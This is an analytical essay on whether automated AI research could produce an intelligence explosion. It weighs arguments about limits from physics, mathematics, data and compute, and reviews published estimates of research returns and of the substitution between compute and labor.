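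### Limits from physics and mathematics

The laws of physics limit computer hardware. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Walsh suggests that intelligence could also have its own limits, just as a person can apparently maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is either near such a limit or far below it.

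Some mathematical problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a much faster computer can solve only slightly larger ones. If a computer can just manage to check every possible order of 20 items, one a million times as fast could manage only 24 in the same time. Other problems can't be solved by any general method, however much computing power is available.

Walsh admits that these results mostly concern worst cases, and that approximate methods are often good enough for AI, though they have limits too. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would not have to solve impossible problems, because there are plenty of hard but solvable ones. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI is impossible, and people have repeatedly designed better AIs without finding the best possible design.

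Yampolskiy adds that the physical limits may be too far away to matter in practice. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky calls the mistake of taking comfort from such limits "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

### Can a system improve its own predictions?

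Benthall makes the argument from limits more precise by working out the recalcitrance of one ability, prediction. Planning of almost any kind depends on prediction, including planning how to improve oneself. If prediction is very hard to improve, he argues, a system cannot explode in intelligence by its own efforts. His model of a predictor uses Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the system sees new data D. P(H|D) is the probability of H afterwards. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing that data if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of seeing it whether or not H is true.

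Suppose an AI thinks a new training method has a 10% chance of working. It runs a test that gives a good result 80% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One good result raises the probability to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. Benthall lists four things the AI could improve.

- **Accuracy.** Many systems only approximate this calculation, so they could do it more exactly. But after one good result, even a perfect calculator gets 31%.
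- **Speed.** The AI could reach 31% sooner with a better algorithm, until it reached the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** If the AI had started at 50%, one good result would have taken it to 80%. However, Benthall defines the prior as whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- **Data.** The AI could run more tests. Benthall knows of no upper limit here, but the system must interact with the world to get data, so the difficulty depends on the world.

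He concludes that a system can't get far by modifying only itself, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. He says this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

A limit only slows a system that is close to it, and Benthall does not estimate how close any system is. Software efficiency has recently been doubling within months, so AI is evidently not near the limit on speed. Benthall's definition of the prior is the only reason it is impossible to improve. In practice, a model learns general patterns during training that give it a better starting point for new problems, and developers can pass these patterns on to the next model.

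AI systems can also collect data and run experiments, so the argument applies mainly to a system that has no contact with the outside world. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a similar result by Zenil, who argues that language models training on their own output cannot improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or build symbolic models. The survey therefore distinguishes recursive self-improvement from unbounded self-improvement. AI companies have no reason to cut their systems off from new data, but collecting it can be slow.

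Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how experiment time limits progress. A more intelligent agent in his model chooses better ideas to test, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one idea in ten is good. An agent that picks a good idea 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, succeeds on 91% of its tests. An agent that picks a good idea 10% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, succeeds on 19%. The first agent is less than five times as fast as the second, and would be at most nine times as fast however rare good ideas were.

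In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 units when each test took 100 times as long. But a clever agent in the model can't invent a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once, so the model probably understates the value of intelligence. Luuk also accepts that progress could be much faster in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, though training a large model can still take months.

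### Brains, culture and linear science

François Chollet argued more broadly in a 2017 essay that improving a brain alone could not make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, because intelligence also depends on the outside world. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact may never acquire language. Chollet thinks the cleverest people have not taken over the world because our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, computers and institutions, which civilization has been improving for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion.

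In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience, but not that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed only three days of practice to surpass human players. He also thinks that differences between people are too small to show what a much better brain could do, just as the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't.

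The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence against the claim that brains hardly matter. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, as it was in the debate with Hanson. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and observations of later centuries. An AI would start with nearly everything people have written down, so it would face this problem only where the necessary knowledge did not exist yet.

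Yudkowsky himself expects the outside world to slow progress. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast and they still had access to computers, he guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. That would lose 95% of the potential gain but still be an enormous speed-up.

Chollet also argues that science progresses linearly even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he judged that physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, despite having far more scientists. He explained this with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the set of discoveries with the most impact that they have the capacity to make. On average, the first gets 801 points of impact, the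 second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet described this decline as exponential, but an exponential decline from 801 to 310 would next reach about 120. The field also has to run out eventually, because he gave it a fixed number of discoveries. He then modeled a self-improving AI whose discoveries shrink exponentially in value, and found that its progress fell towards zero. This model uses the same mathematics as Walsh's halving gains. Chollet allowed that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. He also allowed that new fields keep opening up, but expected them to become less important too.

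Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but he blames this on badly run institutions. He also objects to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, because the world economy has. Neither example shows what would happen to AI, since the economy also grew by adding people and capital.

The straight line may also come from the choice of scale. If people judge scientific progress in doublings, exponential growth in knowledge feels steady to them. In the research equation, exponentially growing effort would produce that kind of growth whether r was above or below 1.

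In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet said that people can certainly speed up problem-solving, but that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. Thorstad gives an example. If programmers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky replies that clever people often find ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why a lack of wheat did not stop the economy from growing in the Middle Ages. But people don't always find them quickly. Even if the bottleneck remains, a program that runs ten times as fast has improved a great deal.

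### Ceilings, rising difficulty and outside bottlenecks

These arguments predict different patterns of recalcitrance. A ceiling makes recalcitrance rise without limit as the system approaches the best possible design, but may have little effect before then. If ideas get harder to find, recalcitrance per doubling rises throughout, but a growing workforce can compensate. An outside bottleneck can make recalcitrance rise suddenly, then fall again when someone supplies the missing chips, data or experimental results.

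| Obstacle | Arguments for it | Effect in the research equation | What would show how much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Walsh's halving gains; limits from physics and mathematics; Benthall on accuracy and speed; Chollet's fixed supply of discoveries | r eventually falls below 1 | How far today's AI is from the limit |
| Rising difficulty | Thorstad's pond; the complexity brake | β is above 0 | Whether β is larger than λ |
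| Outside bottleneck | Benthall on data; Luuk on experiments; Chollet on environment and culture | Extra AI labor adds less, because research also needs other inputs | How well AI labor can replace the scarce input |

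## Have ideas in AI research been getting harder to find?

The history of a field can show roughly how fast its research has been getting harder. Economists usually measure this with research productivity, the field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated it for a range of industries, products and firms, and found it falling sharply everywhere they looked. In their best-known example, computer chips, research productivity halved roughly every ten years, which produced the eighteen-fold fall that Thorstad cites.

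The American economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. Between 1948 and 2014, its productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labor and capital) grew by an average of 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Research effort grew nearly thirtyfold over the period, yet productivity growth rose and fell only slightly (Conversable Economist, *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity*, 2020).

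Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, but the returns to research effort, r, differed greatly. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. Forethought reports similar figures for the price of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be too high. For the American economy, r was 0.27 (1.41 divided by 5.15), or 0.32 by Bloom and colleagues' own method. So research productivity can fall steeply whether r is above or below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

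The American figures may be weak evidence anyway. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This estimate and productivity rose so steadily together that 66 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity, and dividing one growth rate by the other would produce a number even if that were true.

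### Calculating r for software

For software, the output is usually algorithmic efficiency. Forethought makes one very simple estimate for algorithms of all kinds, not just those used in AI. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought tells readers not to put much trust in this estimate, and most programmers are not trying to invent better algorithms.

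The division itself is another source of error. It works well if output and effort have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into a fixed ratio, but otherwise the result can be badly wrong.

Chess is a good example because the open-source program Stockfish has unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted rating gains into the extra computing that would have produced the same gains, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4.

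But when they fitted the full research equation to the data, they got an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, if testing grows by 23% a year, efficiency should eventually grow by about 19% a year (0.83 × 23). Stockfish was improving much faster than this. In the model, that means it was still using up easy gains and would later slow down, so simple division overestimates r.

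The fit also shows that Stockfish's r is below the threshold of 1 mostly because extra simultaneous effort adds so little. λ is only 0.39, so running twice as many tests at once speeds up progress by just 31%. Difficulty rises more moderately, with a β of 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 39% more work than the last.

An r of 1 is only a little more than one standard error from the estimate, so these data don't rule out acceleration. They also include one big jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Epoch AI still gives this estimate more weight than those for other kinds of software because the data are much better.

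### Estimates for AI

Nobody has records this good for AI research. For computer vision and three other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started by assuming a 90% probability that r was between 0.03 and 37.5, then narrowed that range using the rate of progress and the number of people who had published in the field. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach in 2025 for three subfields of AI, including language models. Chan and colleagues rely on their results.

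Intervals in the table are 90% unless noted otherwise. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling and transport.

| Field | Measure of progress | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing needed for a given strength, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
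| Computer vision | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training, halving every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Efficiency, doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
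| Computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software in general | Efficiency and new abilities | About 1 to 4 | A judgment, with no formal interval | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the intervals for SAT solvers and language models lie entirely above 1. The SAT solver interval depends on a very rough figure. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time by assuming that hardware doubled every two years and relying on a paper that said algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The best evidence for an r above 1 is therefore the language model estimate, whose interval starts at 1.07.

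These estimates are weaker evidence on whether ideas have been getting harder to find. For every field except chess, the method assumed that β was positive, which ruled out the possibility that ideas were getting easier to find. The estimates of how much harder they were getting are also imprecise. Erdil and colleagues' interval for β in computer vision runs from 0.22 to 4.05. At the low end, each doubling of efficiency takes 17% more work than the last, and at the high end it takes about 17 times as much.

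Forethought starts from estimates like these and adjusts them. Gains made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and abilities that efficiency doesn't measure could plausibly double it again. Forethought then lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing, because growing hardware may have made past software progress easier. These adjustments are reasonable, but each is roughly large enough to change whether progress speeds up or slows down.

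### Who did the research?

The number of published authors is a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. This idea owes a lot to work on computer vision, but a count of authors who work on language would leave out the vision researchers.

Counting only a field's own authors could bias r in either direction. A new field often grows quickly because it starts with so few people. If it also depends on older fields that are growing more slowly, the count overstates the growth of total effort, and the estimate of r is too low. If the count misses inputs that grew faster than the number of authors, the estimate is too high.

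Compute is an obvious candidate for an input that grew faster. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by what a leading company actually used, with figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onward. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. As natural logarithms, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, so:

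growth of effort = (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If only staff counted as effort, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. So r for the same company can be above or below the threshold, depending on whether compute counts as research effort.

The lower figure isn't clearly better. It leaves out academics and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also used. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. But many outside ideas may be of little use to a leading company, because nobody has tested them on models as large as the ones it trains. The calculation also relies on simple division, which for chess gave a figure nearly three times as high as the better estimate.

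Another problem is that rapid progress can be a cause of hiring as well as a result of it, because companies hire more people in areas that look promising. Erdil and colleagues tried to correct for this in the chess data but found no way to do so, and they think it could make their estimate either too high or too low.

### Measuring progress by what is left over

Researchers can count authors, but they can't observe software progress directly, so they usually estimate how much AI would have improved from extra training compute alone and credit software with the rest. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labor and capital don't explain. Overestimating the effect of compute therefore means underestimating software progress, and vice versa.

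These mistakes could be large. Relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill argues that the standard estimate for language models, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, may be about ten times too high because compute and efficiency rose together.

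A tenfold error in the estimated gain changes r by much less than tenfold, because r depends on the number of doublings. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, and a 2,200-fold gain is 11.1. If r falls in proportion, the central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to about 1.45. That is still above 1, but part of the interval around it would fall below 1.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Most of the estimates cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out later training and better ways of using the finished model. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth ten times as much pretraining compute. If the count of researchers includes people who worked on these improvements but the measure of progress excludes their results, r will be too low.

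Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that seem to agree, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight, six and seven and a half months. It argues that the first two, which concern training, are misleading for different reasons, and that the third, which concerns the cost of running a finished model, is probably right. It attributes most of that third gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If so, the gain partly depends on someone first training the larger model.

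### Ideas that only pay off at scale

The most serious problem is that some ideas save much more compute in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the ideas that produced the 22,000-fold gain, but could not reproduce anything close to it with small models.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. They replaced one part at a time, such as the method for tracking word order or the rule for adjusting the model during training, with an older version. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts saved less than a third of the compute, and none that they tested this way halved it.

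The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the change to the transformer from the older LSTM design, suggested a 21.7-fold improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes at once, they got 7.9-fold. They then added estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested:

- a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text
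- a threefold gain from better training data
- a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into pieces

The total was about 76-fold, which left a gap of around 290-fold.

To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. After subtracting the prediction error that no model could remove, they found that the rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. Given these exponents, the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In their experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

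A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089. Those improvements therefore made transformers somewhat better but hardly changed how much extra compute helped them.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change that mattered more at larger scales. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small models but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 and got the following gains.

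| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the standard estimate. Better data, untested changes or errors in the paper's own extrapolation could explain the gap.

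The extrapolation is the weakest part, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and they projected the results to training runs thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. People have also spent far more time learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with the same attention. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because the transformer's advantage grew within the tested range.

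### Progress without new ideas

Scale dependence can make software progress appear rapid even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with an LSTM, its algorithms would appear to become about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they would stay twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

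The compute used to train notable models has risen about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that researchers credit to new ideas may come from old ideas that help more as compute grows. Chan and colleagues agree that this would make estimates of r too high for a world where compute is fixed.

The standard estimate has efficiency growing 2.83-fold a year, or 1.5 doublings, while growth of 63% a year is 0.7 doublings. If all of that 0.7 came from scaling up old ideas, only about half of the measured progress would be left, and the central estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 1. This rough calculation combines figures from different studies and probably subtracts too much for the years when the transformer was new. But it is enough to remove the best evidence that r is comfortably above the threshold.

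Hardware growth may also have a less direct effect. Forethought suggests that each increase in hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy ideas, because nobody had yet tried to design algorithms for models of the size it allowed. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and the easy ideas would run out sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then make algorithms far better, but AI would hardly improve until someone built more data centers.

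Scale dependence doesn't rule out rapid progress on fixed hardware, though. A leading company already has an enormous number of chips, so if its AI researchers found another idea as good as the transformer, it would get the large-scale benefit immediately. But such an idea would be difficult to find, because it might look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing method, and the researchers could discard it before trying it at a scale where it worked.

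### Experiments instead of old data

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to see how much progress came from data.
- Give researchers compute budgets at random, and see how much the ones with less compute manage to discover.
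- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run a similar experiment to the first, at a fairly small scale and only on pretraining. For the model, they compared the methods behind GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with those behind the much newer OLMo-2. For the data, they compared OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, with much larger and more carefully filtered collections from 2025. Most of the improvement came from the data.

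Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Both sets of methods use transformers, so the experiment leaves out the switch to that architecture, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most valuable change. Still, the two studies agree that the many improvements to the transformer added fairly little.

The same idea had appeared a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which also included signs that algorithms were starting to matter more. Developers had begun to adopt larger changes in model design and a new training method called Muon. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, had started to work well for language models. But its success depended partly on data, because models first had to be good enough to succeed some of the time.

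If most software progress has come from improvements in data, past estimates of r partly measure how hard it is to collect and filter text. Those estimates may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would face. Automated researchers might run out of good text to find, or they might be very good at checking data and writing new training problems.

The scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are a small version of the third proposal. A full version would have to test new algorithms at the scale of the largest company training runs, which only a few companies could afford. The second proposal also needs a company willing to choose at random who gets its chips.

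It would be cheaper for companies to publish what they already know. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists could then estimate r from what the companies put into research instead of from the number of authors.

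## Can AI research speed up without more chips and data?

Most estimates of r count only researchers, but AI research also needs compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, did AI research. If these systems shared the chips that a few thousand people use now, each would get less than a hundredth of the compute a human researcher gets, and most might spend their time waiting for results.

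Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and the other 10% for the final training runs of models it released. Speeding up research without more chips would therefore depend on whether better or more plentiful thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages. If a company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2 and the inputs are substitutes. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5 and they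 are complements.

Suppose a company's compute (K) and research labor (L) both start at 1 and matter equally. When σ is 2, the standard formula for effective research effort is (½√K + ½√L)². A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips produce (0.5 + 5)², or about 30 times the effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula is 2 / (1/K + 1/L), and the same hundred-fold increase produces only 1.98 times the effort.

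| Researchers, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | Just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | Just under 2 |

When σ is 0.5, the company can never quite double its effort without more chips, however many researchers it adds. When σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing without more chips, just as extra taxi drivers add nothing without more cars.

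Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this combined effort, F, into the research equation in place of labor alone:

dA/dt = δ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, but K does not. Whether progress then accelerates depends on σ. In the table, γ is the weight of compute in research (½ in the example above).

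| σ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, or r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β, or r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, the compute bottleneck does not change the threshold. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and the company then progresses as if it had a fixed number of researchers. Progress could accelerate only if each doubling of efficiency took less work than the last. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion by themselves.

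Compute made up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending in the figures that Ho and Whitfill used. If γ is also two-thirds, r has to be above 3, and none of the central estimates for AI research is that high.

### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its research, the way that mix changes with prices shows how easily one can replace the other.

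The quality of the data varies. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental cost of the chips each company was probably using at the time.

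They had almost no data on research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ in two ways. Their baseline version counts research compute directly, so an experiment that was useful in 2016 is just as useful in 2024. Their frontier version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. It therefore counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier run a company could afford:

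E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a frontier run from a run one-thousandth the size, x is 1,000.

The two versions gave opposite answers.

| Data used | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
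| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Corrected for other causes of rising wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main frontier estimate of σ is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the frontier version, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, while in the baseline version they can largely make up for a shortage of compute.

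The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the baseline version, they were buying more compute because it had become cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. But frontier runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share of their money on frontier experiments, they presumably couldn't replace those experiments with researchers.

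Whitfill and Wu could not tell which version was right. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. One reasonable change to the compute prices also lowers the baseline estimate of σ below 1.

The frontier version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies research compute was nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

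Even good data from this period might not settle the question, because compute was getting cheaper relative to labor and the data show how companies replaced labor with compute. Automated research would make labor cheap and leave compute scarce, and companies have never had to organize their research around a surplus of excellent researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they suggest a randomized experiment, but they would vary labor as well as compute, perhaps using AI systems as the labor to save money. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

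### Getting more out of the same chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, regards limited compute as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. In a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he considers how automated researchers might get around this limit. They could run smaller experiments, get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, make experiments more compute-efficient, and choose them more carefully.

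If an experiment takes a hundredth of the compute, a company can run a hundred times as many. Smaller experiments work well for improvements that help equally at every scale. However, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and test, so small experiments are least useful for finding them. The transformer's growing advantage in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fits this pattern.

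Some improvements need hardly any experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Researchers can often check this kind of gain by timing the code. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

Better extrapolation could help with the larger ideas. In the frontier version, raising x from 10 to 1,000 gives a company a hundred times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But x has to keep rising, because a constant x, however high, does not change the condition for acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and think that more research could plausibly improve the methods. But extrapolation can easily go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues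 used it to work out their advice on how to use extra compute, and the Chinchilla paper corrected that advice two years later.

The strongest reply seems to be that experiments can be made to use less compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so effective effort doubles whether they are substitutes or complements, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1 for any σ.

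Whitfill and Wu reply that better software also advances the frontier runs that experiments have to match. Suppose a company has 900 units of compute for experiments and uses another 100 for its frontier run, so it can run nine experiments of that size. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can reproduce its old frontier model with 50 units, and could run 18 experiments at that level. But if it still uses 100 units for its frontier run and trains a more capable model, a full-size experiment also takes 100 units, so it can still run only nine.

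The rejoinder is convincing for a company that always trains the most capable model its chips allow. A company could instead keep its models at the same level and use the saved compute to run more copies and more experiments. That might produce the "labour explosion" that Ord describes, in which the number of researchers grows but they get no cleverer. Even then, the compute needed to run finished models and the compute needed for experiments might not fall at the same rate, because a method that reduces the first does not necessarily reduce the second.

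Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, an AI that did more thinking got more out of each unit of experimental compute. As in Luuk's model, though, the gains from better choices are limited. They could produce a large jump, but they can't sustain acceleration for long unless the researchers also find new, more informative kinds of experiment.

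If frontier-size experiments are necessary, better extrapolation is the most important of these replies. It is also the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how small an experiment can be and still be informative about frontier models.

### Running out of data

Data could be a second limit. Language models have learned mainly from text on the internet and from examples that people wrote for them. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

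In mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, developers get around the shortage of data by having models generate their own. A model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes compute, so a shortage of chips can limit how much data the model generates. If a model solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, it has to make about 100 attempts to get one success to learn from.

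Much of AI research suits this method. An AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the resulting model improves. Progress in biology, by contrast, might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. An AI can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but finding out which of them work in patients takes much longer.

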